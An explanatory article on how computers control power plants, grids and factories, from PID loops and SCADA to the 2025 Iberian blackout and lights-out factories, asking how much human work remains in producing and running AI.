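# Computer control of power plants and factories, and the shrinking human part in building and running AI

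## Control loops, computers and the people around a machine

Industrial automation is the use of devices, today mostly computers, to control machinery without a person steering it from moment to moment. In power plants, electricity grids and factories, computers read temperatures, pressures and voltages, and respond by opening valves, switching breakers and changing motor speeds. People build, watch and repair the equipment, supply it with fuel and materials, and choose what it should produce. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on both these computers and these people, because an AI system runs on chips from a factory and electricity from a grid, in a building full of cooling equipment. The human part has shrunk more in some kinds of work than in others.

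### The control loop

A gas-fired boiler that makes steam for a hospital laundry might need to keep the steam at a pressure of 10 bar. When the laundry starts more machines, they draw more steam and the pressure falls. A gauge measures the drop, a controller compares the reading with 10 bar, and a motor opens the gas valve a little further. The fire grows, the pressure recovers, and the motor partly closes the valve.

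This cycle of measuring, comparing and acting is a control loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the usual terms in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The gauge is a sensor, the motorized valve is an actuator and the target pressure is the set point. "Operational technology" means all programmable equipment that monitors or acts on the physical world. The guide also describes three ways to run this equipment. In a closed loop, like the boiler's, the result of each action feeds into the next one. A heater on a timer is an open loop, because it follows fixed settings whatever the temperature. In manual mode, a person does all the controlling.

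A simple household thermostat closes the loop crudely. It switches the heating fully on below the set point and fully off above it, and the room temperature swings back and forth. Industry mostly uses a smoother rule, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

u(t) = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the error, the set point minus the measurement. The command to the actuator is u, in this case how far to open the gas valve. Kp, Ki and Kd are gains, numbers an engineer chooses to suit the particular boiler.

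The proportional term, Kp·e, responds to the present error, so the further the pressure is below 10 bar, the wider the valve opens. Used alone, it leaves the pressure slightly low, because if the error reached zero the term would be zero too and the valve would shut. The pressure settles where the remaining error holds the valve just open enough. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) give the example of a slow process that should rise by one unit. It falls short by 1/(1 + Kp), which is half a unit at a gain of 1, a third at a gain of 2 and a sixth at a gain of 5. Raising the gain further makes the process oscillate, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

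The integral term, Ki·∫e dt, adds up the error over time. While the pressure is below 10 bar, the sum keeps growing and the valve keeps opening. The loop can settle only at zero error, because a steady nonzero error would keep changing the integral and therefore the command to the valve. Åström and Murray note that in early controllers people removed the leftover error by adjusting a "reset value" by hand. Integral action made that adjustment automatic, a small early case of work passing from an operator to a device.

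The derivative term, Kd·de/dt, responds to how fast the error is changing. Together with the proportional term, it extends the current trend in a straight line and acts on the error predicted for a moment later, which damps the oscillation. The derivative term also magnifies sensor noise, and engineers often leave it out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of the controllers had only the proportional and integral terms, 3.7% had all three, and 1.9% used something more advanced. An older survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper found that 97% belonged to the PID family.

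Most of what keeps industrial equipment steady is therefore arithmetic that fits on one line. It involves no learning, and someone has to choose the set point and the gains. Its main advantages over a person are speed and consistency, since loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes for as long as the process runs.

### From sensor to control room

On a factory floor, the loop is often run by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. It converts the sensor's continuous electrical signal into numbers, does its calculation and converts the result back into a signal for the machine. The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* compares this last step to what a digital music player does with sound. Engineers load the PLC with instructions for switching, timing, counting and PID control. A small installation, such as a single assembly line, may have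 no central server or operator screen.

A refinery or power station has many control loops, so it uses a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers and operator screens that runs the whole plant. Local controllers hold individual temperatures and flows steady at set points sent by a supervisory computer. One loop can also set the target for another. For example, a calculation of how much steam the turbine needs can set the target for the boiler's pressure loop, which then moves the gas valve. Dividing the work among controllers also limits the damage when one fails.

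Pipelines, water networks and power grids cover long distances, so their operators rely on supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A control center collects readings from remote sites by cable, radio or satellite and sends commands back. In one NIST example, it collects readings every 5 or 60 seconds. Equipment at each site runs the local loops in the meantime, and some protective devices can act without instructions from the center. A power station's distributed control system (DCS) runs the plant and exchanges data with the grid's SCADA system to match the station's output to the grid's needs.

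Engineers often draw all this as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies used it in December 2025 to show where AI fits. The table condenses the examples in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
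| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Their readings serve as training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | DCS, SCADA and operator screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow and data analysis |

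In most of these examples, AI gives advice and older, simpler code controls the equipment. The agencies place language models mainly at the business levels and write that such models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in a plant. They gave examples and advice but did not count how many plants use AI in each way.

### Five kinds of work

A control loop takes over the job of operating a machine, which means watching the readings and adjusting the controls. People also build the machine, maintain it, supply it with fuel and materials, and decide what it is for. These jobs often belong to different employers, and automating the operator's job does not in itself automate the others.

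Steam boilers make a good example because operating them used to mean standing next to them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, reported a significant increase in unmanned boilers in *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), mainly because electronic controls had become more reliable. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024) lays out the steps by which the operator can withdraw:

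- With very basic controls, a trained operator stays within sight and earshot of the alarms the whole time the boiler runs.
- If the boiler shuts itself down safely after any fault, the operator can do other jobs on site but has to be able to reach the boiler house within five minutes.
- With further automatic equipment, a daily visit is enough, provided that someone with simple training is on site to respond to an alarm. That person's task may be no more than pressing a red button and phoning the operator.
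- With continuous remote monitoring and automatic checks of the water chemistry, the operator may come only once every 72 hours.

Between those visits, nobody on site operates the boiler in the ordinary sense, but it still needs people for other work. Every week someone has to lower the water level on purpose to test that the low-water cut-out works. Outside examiners inspect the pressure system under a written scheme. Sensors can detect when the salt and chemicals for water treatment are running low, but someone has to refill the tanks. People from many trades design and install the boiler. The owner has to decide how much steam the site needs and how serious it would be to lose it. The Combustion Engineering Association notes that even a boiler with the highest level of automation may need an operator in constant attendance if the process it feeds cannot do without steam.

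An operator still has to be present when a boiler warms up from cold and after a lock-out, a safety shutdown that only a manual reset can end. The Society of Operations Engineers, a British professional body, also says in *Is your boiler house safe* that some supervision has to remain even with self-monitoring safety systems and remote access. The Combustion Engineering Association says the 72-hour arrangement is extremely rare, partly because the monitoring equipment is so expensive to install and maintain. Some of the money the owner saves on operators pays for technicians to look after the sensors.

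Automation has seldom eliminated an entire occupation, perhaps because few occupations consist only of operating a machine. According to Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*, James Bessen of Boston University examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Elevators still have builders, mechanics and inspectors. Bessen counted whole occupations, so his result doesn't measure how many jobs were lost within those that survived.

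### The removal test

Headcount is a poor guide to how much a process depends on people. A plant with three employees may stop without them just as surely as one with three thousand. A more informative test is to consider how far output would fall without the people, and then how far it would fall with the people but without the machines. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, builds on this test in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

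Her example is farming. If farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. If the machines stayed and the people went, yields would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters would just sit there. The two losses add up to more than 190%, and there is no mistake in that. People and machines are complements. Most of the harvest needs both of them, so it counts as lost whichever one goes. (The 90% is Cotra's rough judgment and not a measurement, but the point survives any plausible figure.)

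Cotra uses the test to define three thresholds. H is the share of output lost when the people are removed, and M is the share lost when the machines are removed.

- **Adequacy:** H falls below 100% for the first time. The machines can produce something without people, however little and however badly.
- **Parity:** M becomes larger than H. Losing the machines now hurts more than losing the people, although people may still be better at many of the individual tasks.
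- **Supremacy:** H becomes negative, which means that output rises when the people leave.

Chess has passed all three thresholds. A person with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by playing whatever the first program recommends, so the person adds cost and no benefit. In Cotra's judgment, no major sector of the economy has reached even adequacy. Farming shows why that threshold deserves its own name. Although a loss of ninety-odd percent is numerically close to a total loss, it still leaves a small harvest.

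The answer also depends on how long one waits, so anyone who uses the test has to state the period. Suppose that everyone connected with a 72-hour boiler vanished. Its steam output might not fall in the first hour. Within a year, though, the water would go out of limits or a sensor would fail, the boiler would lock itself out, and all output would stop because nobody would be there to reset it. Cotra's thresholds make most sense over the longer period, in which equipment wears out and stocks run down.

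Nobody is likely to run the full experiment. Cotra points out that no one would bother to hand work over to AI systems that could only just manage it, so the point at which they became able to do it could easily pass unnoticed. Evidence has to come from smaller, unplanned losses of people or computers, such as strikes and computer failures, and from studying who does which job.

### The AI production stack

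For AI, the process to test is the AI production stack, meaning everything it takes to make and run AI systems. Cotra describes much of its physical side in *Self-sufficient AI*, a Planned Obsolescence post from January 2026. The stack consists of mines for high-purity quartz and other raw materials, plants that make silicon wafers, fabs (the factories that turn wafers into chips), the manufacturers of the fabs' equipment, data centers, the power plants and grids that supply them, and the software and research that turn the chips into a working AI system.

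It is harder to say where the stack ends. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee for *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, objected that the chips and energy behind AI are difficult to separate from the rest of the economy, since someone also has to mine the ores and organize the transport. Lee's examples of leftover human work are mundane, such as setting a box of parts next to a robot that cannot walk over to get it, or climbing a telephone pole to replace a fiber-optic cable. He and Cotra differ by decades on when machines could do all of this themselves. Until then, the people who do such work may have leverage, the ability to influence another party because it needs something you can withhold.

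## How computers came to run power plants and the grid

### From keeping records to moving valves

Power companies were early buyers of industrial computers, but their first machines only kept records. In September 1958 Louisiana Power & Light began using a Daystrom computer at its steam station in Sterlington, Louisiana. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) counts it as the first computer installation in industry. The company's own account, *The Operational Information System and Automation of Sterlington Steam Electric Station* (Reine, 1960), describes the equipment that scanned the sensors, digitized their signals, and stored and displayed the results. It also covers the problems of fitting this equipment into the plant's normal routine.

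The operators still ran the boilers. A data logger did no more for the control loop than a conventional recorder, and *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) judged that it could seldom pay for itself in process plants. But loggers gave engineers practice in getting a plant's readings into a computer, a skill they would need before a computer could control anything.

In March 1959 Texaco connected an RW-300 computer to one unit of its refinery at Port Arthur, Texas. The computer took in 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Five outputs moved the valves that fed the reactor. The other nine changed the set points, or targets, of analog controllers, which do the PID calculation with air pressures or voltages instead of numbers. So the computer mostly worked out the targets, and the older controllers kept the process at them. This arrangement helped because the computer was unreliable, and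 the controllers could hold their last targets if it stopped.

Computers of the 1950s were often out of service. Bennett cites an insurance company whose UNIVAC was available 81% of the time, which was very high for the early part of the decade. An insurer could catch up on its accounts the next day, but a boiler needs control the whole time it is running. Stout and Williams (1995) write in *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* that engineers had a fairly clear idea of computer control by the early fifties but had to wait for small, reliable and affordable machines.

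Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge, which built the RW-300, promised power companies more than supervision. Its sales brochure described a start-up sequence that an operator could begin with one push button. The computer would start the auxiliary equipment, light and warm the boiler, bring the turbine up to speed, connect the generator to the grid and load it. The company also advertised alarms whose limits changed with operating conditions. As an advertisement, the brochure is better evidence of what the company hoped to sell than of what power stations were doing.

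Two chemical companies then tried leaving out the analog controllers altogether, an arrangement called direct digital control. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) began work on it in 1959 and in November 1962 gave a single Ferranti computer 98 control loops at its soda ash plant in Fleetwood, Lancashire. Engineers programmed the machine by pushing pegs into a board, one peg per bit, and it ran for three years. Monsanto's engineers had read about the project in 1961 and got there first, in March 1962, with an ethylene unit that they ran this way for a three-month trial. (Bennett puts the unit in Texas City, the Computer History Museum in Louisiana.)

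Direct control was attractive because adding a loop to an existing computer cost less than buying another controller, and an engineer could change a loop by changing code, without rewiring. Reliability was still a worry, so many early systems kept analog controllers in reserve for the critical loops. These controllers, rather than a human operator, took over automatically if the computer failed to update its output within a set time. Bennett points out that the established instrument makers strongly promoted analog backup because it protected their market.

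By 1965 industry had more than 1,000 digital computers in control applications, though Bennett could not say how many of them controlled valves directly. That year the Digital Equipment Corporation released the PDP-8 for $18,000. Its first computer, six years earlier, had cost $120,000. Cheaper computers made it practical to divide control of a plant among several of them, which led to the distributed control system (DCS). Large power stations could be slow to adopt it. In the late 1980s, thirty years after Sterlington, Public Service Indiana was still planning how to move its Gibson station to distributed control from an analog benchboard, a long desk of dials and switches. Dick's *Justification of Distribution Process Control* set out the economic case for the first phase.

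### Why utilities kept their analog machines

The companies that ran the grid also had to calculate how power would flow through a network if a line failed or a new station opened, and which generators could meet demand most cheaply. The second calculation was called economy loading. *Transitions From Analog to Digital Computing in Electric Power Systems* (Cohn, 2015) describes how utilities kept using analog equipment for economy loading many years after digital computers went on sale.

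*Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025) describes how engineers from the 1930s studied their networks on network analyzers, scale models of the grid built from electrical parts. An engineer could set up a combination of power stations and customers on the model and measure what happened. One participant in a debate of the period saw a psychological advantage in a machine with "such close resemblance to the actual power system". Digital programs for the same work existed by the mid-1950s, but they ran slowly and the computers had too little memory. According to the National Academies' *Analytic Research Foundations for the Next-Generation Electric Grid* (2016), a 1950s computer with 2 kilobytes of memory could solve a network of 50 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers meet.

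Engineers already knew the best method for solving the equations that give the voltages in a network, but the matrix it used was too large for their computers. The matrix has a row and a column for every bus, and an entry is nonzero only where a line joins the two buses or where the row and column belong to the same bus. Cohn and colleagues show the matrix for a modern test network of 25,000 buses, in which 99.986% of the 625 million entries are zero, which leaves fewer than 90,000 to store. In 1967 William Tinney, an engineer at the Bonneville Power Administration in Portland, Oregon, published a way to do the calculation without storing the zeros or multiplying by them. Engineers could then run the method on the computers they had.

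The timing helped because, after the blackout of November 1965, utilities wanted control centers that could test in advance what the next failure would do. That blackout began when a protective relay near Niagara Falls tripped unexpectedly, and it reached 30 million customers in eight US states and Ontario. Fernando Alvarado, one of the 41 engineers whom Cohn's team interviewed or recorded for the project, recalled that the hardware simulators disappeared within two years of Tinney's method. Utilities did not complete the wider change until the mid-1980s.

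These recollections come from people who built the digital methods, and they may exaggerate how obvious it was that the old equipment would be replaced. But the computers' memory limits are documented, and they explain much of the delay. For about two decades the analog machine was often the better tool. Habit probably also slowed the change, since engineers had learned to frame their problems in the form that the network analyzer handled well.

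### How a grid holds its frequency

The most urgent job on a grid, keeping supply and demand in balance, was automatic long before computer control. In an alternating-current grid, all the conventional generators turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When customers use more power than the power stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the grid.

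The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's grid standards, divides the response into layers in *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021). The table gives NERC's approximate times for the layers and people's part in each.

| Layer | Time after a disturbance | What acts | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Energy stored in spinning machines | Nothing |
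| Primary control | 10–60 seconds | Governors on generators; motors that slow down and draw less | Choose the settings beforehand |
| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | A central computer that adjusts selected plants | Supervise, telephone plants, buy or sell power |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Reserve plants | Decide which reserves to call and how to replace them |

A governor controls the speed of a generator. It measures the frequency locally and lets more steam, gas or water into the turbine when the frequency drops. It needs no message from a control center and starts to act within milliseconds to seconds, much faster than an operator could. Older governors were mechanical. A growing number are now functions inside the turbine's own control system, according to NERC (2018), which asked generator owners to check their settings.

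The rule that a governor follows is called droop:

change in output / rated output = −(Δf / f0) / R

Δf is the change in frequency, f0 is the normal frequency and R is the droop setting, typically 4 or 5%. If the frequency falls from 60 to 59.94 Hz, it has fallen by 0.06 Hz, or 0.1%. For a 500 MW unit with 5% droop, dividing 0.1% by 5% gives 2%, so the unit adds 2% of 500 MW, or 10 MW. The frequency would have to fall by 3 Hz for the unit to add its full 500 MW.

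Two things can reduce that 10 MW. Most governors have a deadband, a small range around 60 Hz in which they do nothing, so that they don't constantly adjust the turbine. If the deadband is 0.036 Hz and the governor responds only to the part of the fall beyond it, the unit adds 4 MW. A unit already at full power can't add any.

Droop is proportional control, the first term of the PID rule, so it leaves an error. Engineers accept the error because it lets generators share the load. Lecture notes from Texas A&M University (2019) show a small test network that loses a generator supplying 85 MW. In one version, a single remaining generator makes up the entire loss. In another, both remaining generators, rated at 500 and 250 MW, have a droop of 5%, so each responds in proportion to its size without any signal from the other. If demand stays the same, the larger one adds about 57 MW and the smaller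 one 28 MW, and the frequency settles 0.34 Hz low, at 59.66 Hz.

Losing the same amount of generation lowers the frequency less on a bigger grid. By NERC's figures, a loss of 1,000 MW lowers it by about 0.05 Hz on the grid that covers most of eastern North America and by about 0.15 Hz in Texas. On both grids, governors and slowing motors only stop the fall. Something else has to bring the frequency back to 60 Hz, and someone has to decide which power station should do it.

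That job belongs to the balancing authorities, organizations that each match supply and demand in one area. Each has a computer that calculates its area control error (ACE) at least every six seconds:

ACE = (actual − scheduled net export) − 10B(actual − scheduled frequency)

B is the area's frequency bias, the power it must contribute to correct the grid's frequency, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. By convention it is a negative number, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. (NERC's full formula also has a small correction for meter errors.) Suppose an area is scheduled to export 100 MW but is exporting 80, B is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, and the frequency is 0.02 Hz low. The export is 20 MW short. The frequency term is −10 × (−50) × (−0.02), which is −10 MW. ACE is therefore −30 MW, and the area must generate 30 MW more, of which 20 restores its scheduled export and 10 is its share of raising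 the frequency.

The bias term stops the computer from undoing the work of the governors. If an area is exporting its planned 100 MW when a power station fails elsewhere and the frequency falls by 0.02 Hz, governors in the area raise output, and 10 MW more than planned flows to the neighbors. A computer that controlled only for exports would cut generation by 10 MW when the grid needed it. With the bias term, the two parts of ACE cancel, so ACE is zero and the area keeps sending the extra power. The area that lost the power station has a negative ACE and must replace the missing supply.

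The computer sends its corrections to selected plants as pulses or as new output targets, a process called automatic generation control. Dispatchers make sure these plants have room to raise or lower their output. If the plants are near their limits, a dispatcher can telephone other generators, arrange a power purchase or cut some demand. People therefore still do a good deal to balance a grid, mostly over minutes and hours.

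### Plants without a manual mode

A solar farm now stands next to the old Sterlington station, which opened in 1925, according to the Bossier Press-Tribune's *Entergy Louisiana celebrates the legacy of Sterlington*. The solar farm has no boiler, turbine or governor. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, and an inverter turns it into alternating current by switching electronic components on and off thousands of times a second. Modern wind turbines also connect to the grid through power electronics.

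A skilled person could in principle watch a steam turbine's speed and work the steam valve by hand, even if badly, but nobody can do an inverter's switching by hand. A person can change the inverter's target or turn it off, but software has to shape the current while it runs. Inverter-based plants therefore cannot be under manual control in NIST's sense, with a person doing all the controlling.

The software also controls how the plant behaves in a disturbance. A heavy turbine automatically gives up energy as it slows, but an inverter supplies extra energy only if it is programmed to and has energy to spare. NERC writes that such equipment can imitate inertia and governors "to varying degrees of success". Cohn and colleagues describe inverters that engineers can program to mimic the behavior of the grid, respond to it or perhaps lead it. What an inverter does depends on settings that someone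 chose, perhaps years earlier, and on the rules in force at the time.

### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, such settings helped cause a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) traces the collapse to voltage problems. It was the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

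Unlike frequency, voltage differs from place to place on a grid. Operators adjust it with reactive power, the part of an alternating-current flow that moves back and forth without delivering any energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, only absorb reactive power.

The table combines the panel's times with further detail from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

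| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power swings back and forth on the Iberian grid |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second, slower swing runs across the European grid; measures against the swings include lower exports from Spain and reconnected lines |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb as large renewable plants in Spain reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
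| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, is lost |

The operators had minutes to respond to the swings, and their measures worked, but these also left the lines more lightly loaded, which pushes voltage up. Only 27 seconds then passed between the transformer trip and the loss of the last link, too little time for them to respond.

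Many Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a constant ratio to the power they generated. When their output fell, they absorbed less, regardless of the voltage. This raised the voltage, and protective devices disconnected other plants to prevent damage. Those plants then stopped absorbing reactive power too, which raised the voltage further. Spanish rules let the 400 kV network go as high as 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, and some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, which left little margin for error. The panel also found that some protective devices tripped below the required voltage, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

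Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low, and reconnecting them was manual. ENTSO-E concludes that the rest could not be connected in time because of the processing required. According to pv magazine, operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were providing.

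The automatic defenses worked as designed but did not prevent the blackout. They shed load when the frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. Here the problem was high voltage, and shedding load disconnected equipment that had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. More inertia would not have saved the grid either, according to the panel's simulations. Even the European system for classifying incidents was not suited to an event this fast. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, and Spain spent 16 seconds more than 10% above nominal voltage, according to an extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

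Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had emphasized generators that failed to control voltage as the rules required. The panel confirmed that some conventional plants fell short, but it also listed the manual reactors and the weak rules among the causes, and it assigned no legal responsibility. Both computers and people contributed. Automatic devices disconnected the plants, but people had chosen the settings and approved the rules. Switching the reactors was the one step that waited for a human decision, and it came too late. The panel wants that step automated, and it also wants renewable plants to respond to voltage directly.

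Restoring the grid took until 00:22 the next morning in Portugal and about 04:00 in Spain. Operators restarted some power stations without outside supply, built small islands of working grid around them and joined these up, while also drawing power from France and Morocco. Several islands failed, and crews had to bring power to those regions from their neighbors. Software could hold the grid steady from second to second, but people still had to talk to each other about what to connect during the restart, and the work slowed when voice links to power stations and local network companies broke down. The panel asked for 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks, and for joint training at least every three years.

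### Who has to be in the control room

Many wind, solar and small hydroelectric sites have no permanent staff. Operators monitor and control them from a distant control center, where each person can watch more machines than they could on site. Technicians still have to travel to the sites for inspections and repairs.

Nuclear plants are the main exception, partly because the law sets a minimum crew. For a conventional plant with one operating reactor, US federal regulations require at least two licensed senior operators and two licensed operators on site on every shift. One senior operator has to be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person has to be at the controls. A week has 168 hours, so filling four posts around the clock with people who work 40 hours takes about 17 operators, not counting cover for vacation and training. The plant also needs maintenance, security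 and radiation protection staff.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) new rules for advanced reactors, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. They create a category of "generally licensed" operators for certain plants, with less need for a license tied to a particular site. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says this applies particularly to designs that don't rely on people to carry out the core safety functions. An example would be a reactor that shuts down and cools itself without help.

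A second proposal, Part 57, goes further. The NRC published it in draft on 1 May 2026, and it covers microreactors and other designs whose accidents would have limited consequences. The NRC says the rule would let applicants include off-site or autonomous operation in their plans. Power Magazine reports that a single licensed operator could then oversee a whole fleet, compared with four licensed people for one reactor.

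Both sets of rules depend on whether a reactor stays safe when nobody acts. A microreactor might easily do so by shutting itself down, but to keep supplying electricity for years it would still need someone to inspect it, replace worn parts and deal with the fuel.

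## How computers run factories, and who still works in the most automated ones

Factories use the same control loops as power stations, but they need more kinds of computers. A power station makes the same product year after year, while a factory may switch to a new model every few months, and its machines have to cut, carry, fasten and test solid objects that can jam, slip or arrive bent. Factory workers spend much of their time dealing with whatever goes wrong.

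### From a drawing to a finished part

A round aluminum cover for an electric motor, for example, 100 mm across, begins as a three-dimensional model in a design file. An engineer chooses the cutting tools, their speeds and how to clamp the metal. Software then works out the path of each tool and simulates the cut. If the simulated tool hits a clamp, the engineer has to change the plan before any metal reaches the machine.

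The finished program goes to a numerically controlled machine tool, a mill or lathe that moves according to coordinates instead of being steered by a machinist. Engineers developed numerical control in the 1950s. *Computer Control of Machine Tools* (Reynolds, 1958) describes how a planner listed the points on the drawing where one line or curve met the next, along with the cutting speeds. A device like a typewriter punched the list onto paper tape. A computer read the tape, calculated the path and punched a second tape for the machine.

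The calculation had to allow for the width of the cutter. A drawing shows the edge of the part, but the program steers the center of the tool, which stays one tool radius away from that edge. To mill the rim of the cover, which has a radius of 50 mm, with a cutter 10 mm wide, the center has to follow a circle with a radius of 50 + 5 = 55 mm. If wear has reduced the cutter to 9.8 mm, the radius of that circle has to be 54.9 mm. Without that correction, the cover would come out 0.2 mm too wide.

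Each direction of movement has its own motor and control loop. The set point is a position that moves along the path, and a sensor reports where the tool or table is. On one system Reynolds describes, each pulse from the sensor stood for 0.0002 inch, or 0.005 mm. A modern controller stops the machine if the position strays too far from its target or if a motor has to push too hard. Military aircraft work paid for much of the early equipment, which Reynolds thought was still too expensive for factories in competitive markets.

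A programmable logic controller (PLC) starts the mill only if the aluminum is in place, the clamp is closed, the door is shut and the loading robot has withdrawn. If a signal confirming one of these conditions doesn't arrive in time, the PLC stops the machines and turns on a warning light. It often can't distinguish a missing piece of metal from a dirty sensor, so a technician has to go and look. Before the first PLCs appeared around 1969, factories wired this logic into cabinets of relays (electrically operated switches), which electricians had to rewire when the product changed.

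The robot that loads the mill is a programmable arm. General Motors put one of the first, the Unimate, to work in 1961 handling hot metal castings. Many robots still repeat positions a technician has taught them, and a controller calculates the angle of each joint. The controller stops the arm if the arm meets unexpected resistance, the gripper closes on nothing, or someone opens the safety gate. Some newer robots retry a failed step before stopping. The Japanese company Yaskawa uses AI-equipped robots to assemble other robots in a factory that entered full operation in July 2026. According to Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots*, automatic retries raised the success rate for fastening screws from 99% to more than 99.9%.

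An inspection camera then photographs the cover, and software compares the measurements with the limits on the drawing. Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes air-powered actuators and valves, inspects its own parts this way. According to Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023), when a tool breaks there, the system can shut the machine down or let it keep running and set the suspect parts aside. It can also send the machine corrections for tool wear, which a machinist would otherwise make using a measuring gauge.

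The manufacturing execution system is the software above these machines that schedules and records production. It takes the order for the covers, assigns a machine and a program, and stores the test results with the serial numbers so that the company can trace a bad batch. It can hold an order if material or a test result is missing. Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing uses a system that also adjusts the machines. If the weather changes the thickness of the glue, the software recalculates the pump pressure, according to *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026).

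At each of these steps, if a problem arises that the programmers didn't foresee, the system usually stops and calls someone. How long a factory can run without people depends largely on how often that happens.

### Nights and weekends without staff

A lights-out factory runs for long periods with no workers on the floor. The best-known examples are at the foot of Mount Fuji and belong to FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controllers. Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, reported that more than 2,700 robots worked in 20 factories there. Machine Design repeats an unsourced estimate that FANUC's robots build 50 robots every 24 hours and can run untended for up to 30 days.

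FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* is more modest, claiming unmanned operation only for machining, and for "long hours, including nights and weekends". A weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours, less than a tenth of 30 days. Machining suits unattended work because a machine can keep cutting a stock of metal for hours.

At FANUC, robots do more of the assembly on some products than on others. They do all the work on servo amplifiers, which power the motors, from mounting the circuit boards to testing. Workers and robots together assemble the heavy parts of the company's injection-molding machines. FANUC says finished robots travel automatically to a test area, but does not say how long robot production can run unattended.

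FANUC is still automating small jobs around the machines. At a machining factory that opened in June 2024, it automated the supply of cutting fluid and the exchange of the jaws that hold metal in a lathe. The company's plant-by-plant list doesn't include the number of people who maintain, load and program the equipment, so readers can't tell from it how much labor each robot still takes.

At Fabco-Air, which is much smaller, managers say that workers set up each job during the day and check that it runs properly. The lathes then run all night and all weekend, drawing metal bars from a magazine. In the early years, a machine that stopped at night would phone an employee, who had to come in and restart it. Operators now check an app and decide whether to make the trip. If the machine had only two hours of material left, for example, they can leave it until morning.

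Like the 72-hour boiler, those lathes can run unattended only for a limited time. They might lose no output in one night without people, but after a few weeks they would have no metal left to cut. Siemens, which sells software for unattended production, considers it easiest when a factory makes a standard product on a fixed schedule. But Fabco-Air makes small custom batches this way, so variety doesn't rule out unattended production, at least in machining.

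In *探访“黑灯工厂”* (“A visit to a dark factory”), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Wu and Hong (2026) describe a machine-tool plant in Shenyang, China, at ten in the evening. Automatic carts brought workpieces to more than ten large machining centers, and almost nobody was in sight. A manager told them that a worker used to look after one or two machines at most and had to load them by hand. At an ore-processing plant that they also call a "dark factory", staff run the whole process from a control center two kilometers away.

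### The people in Xiaomi's phone factory

Phones are harder to make without workers than metal parts are, because they contain many small components and the models change often. Xiaomi's Beijing factory, which attracted attention in 2024 for its automated phone production, still had a handful of people monitoring the system. TechSpot noticed them in the company's own video, in what Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, called the War Room. New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* reported that no humans worked on the production lines and that the factory was 100% automated, but that figure covered only what Xiaomi considers the key processes. The company reports that production as a whole is 81% automated, and the press accounts don't explain whether that is a share of steps, machines or working time.

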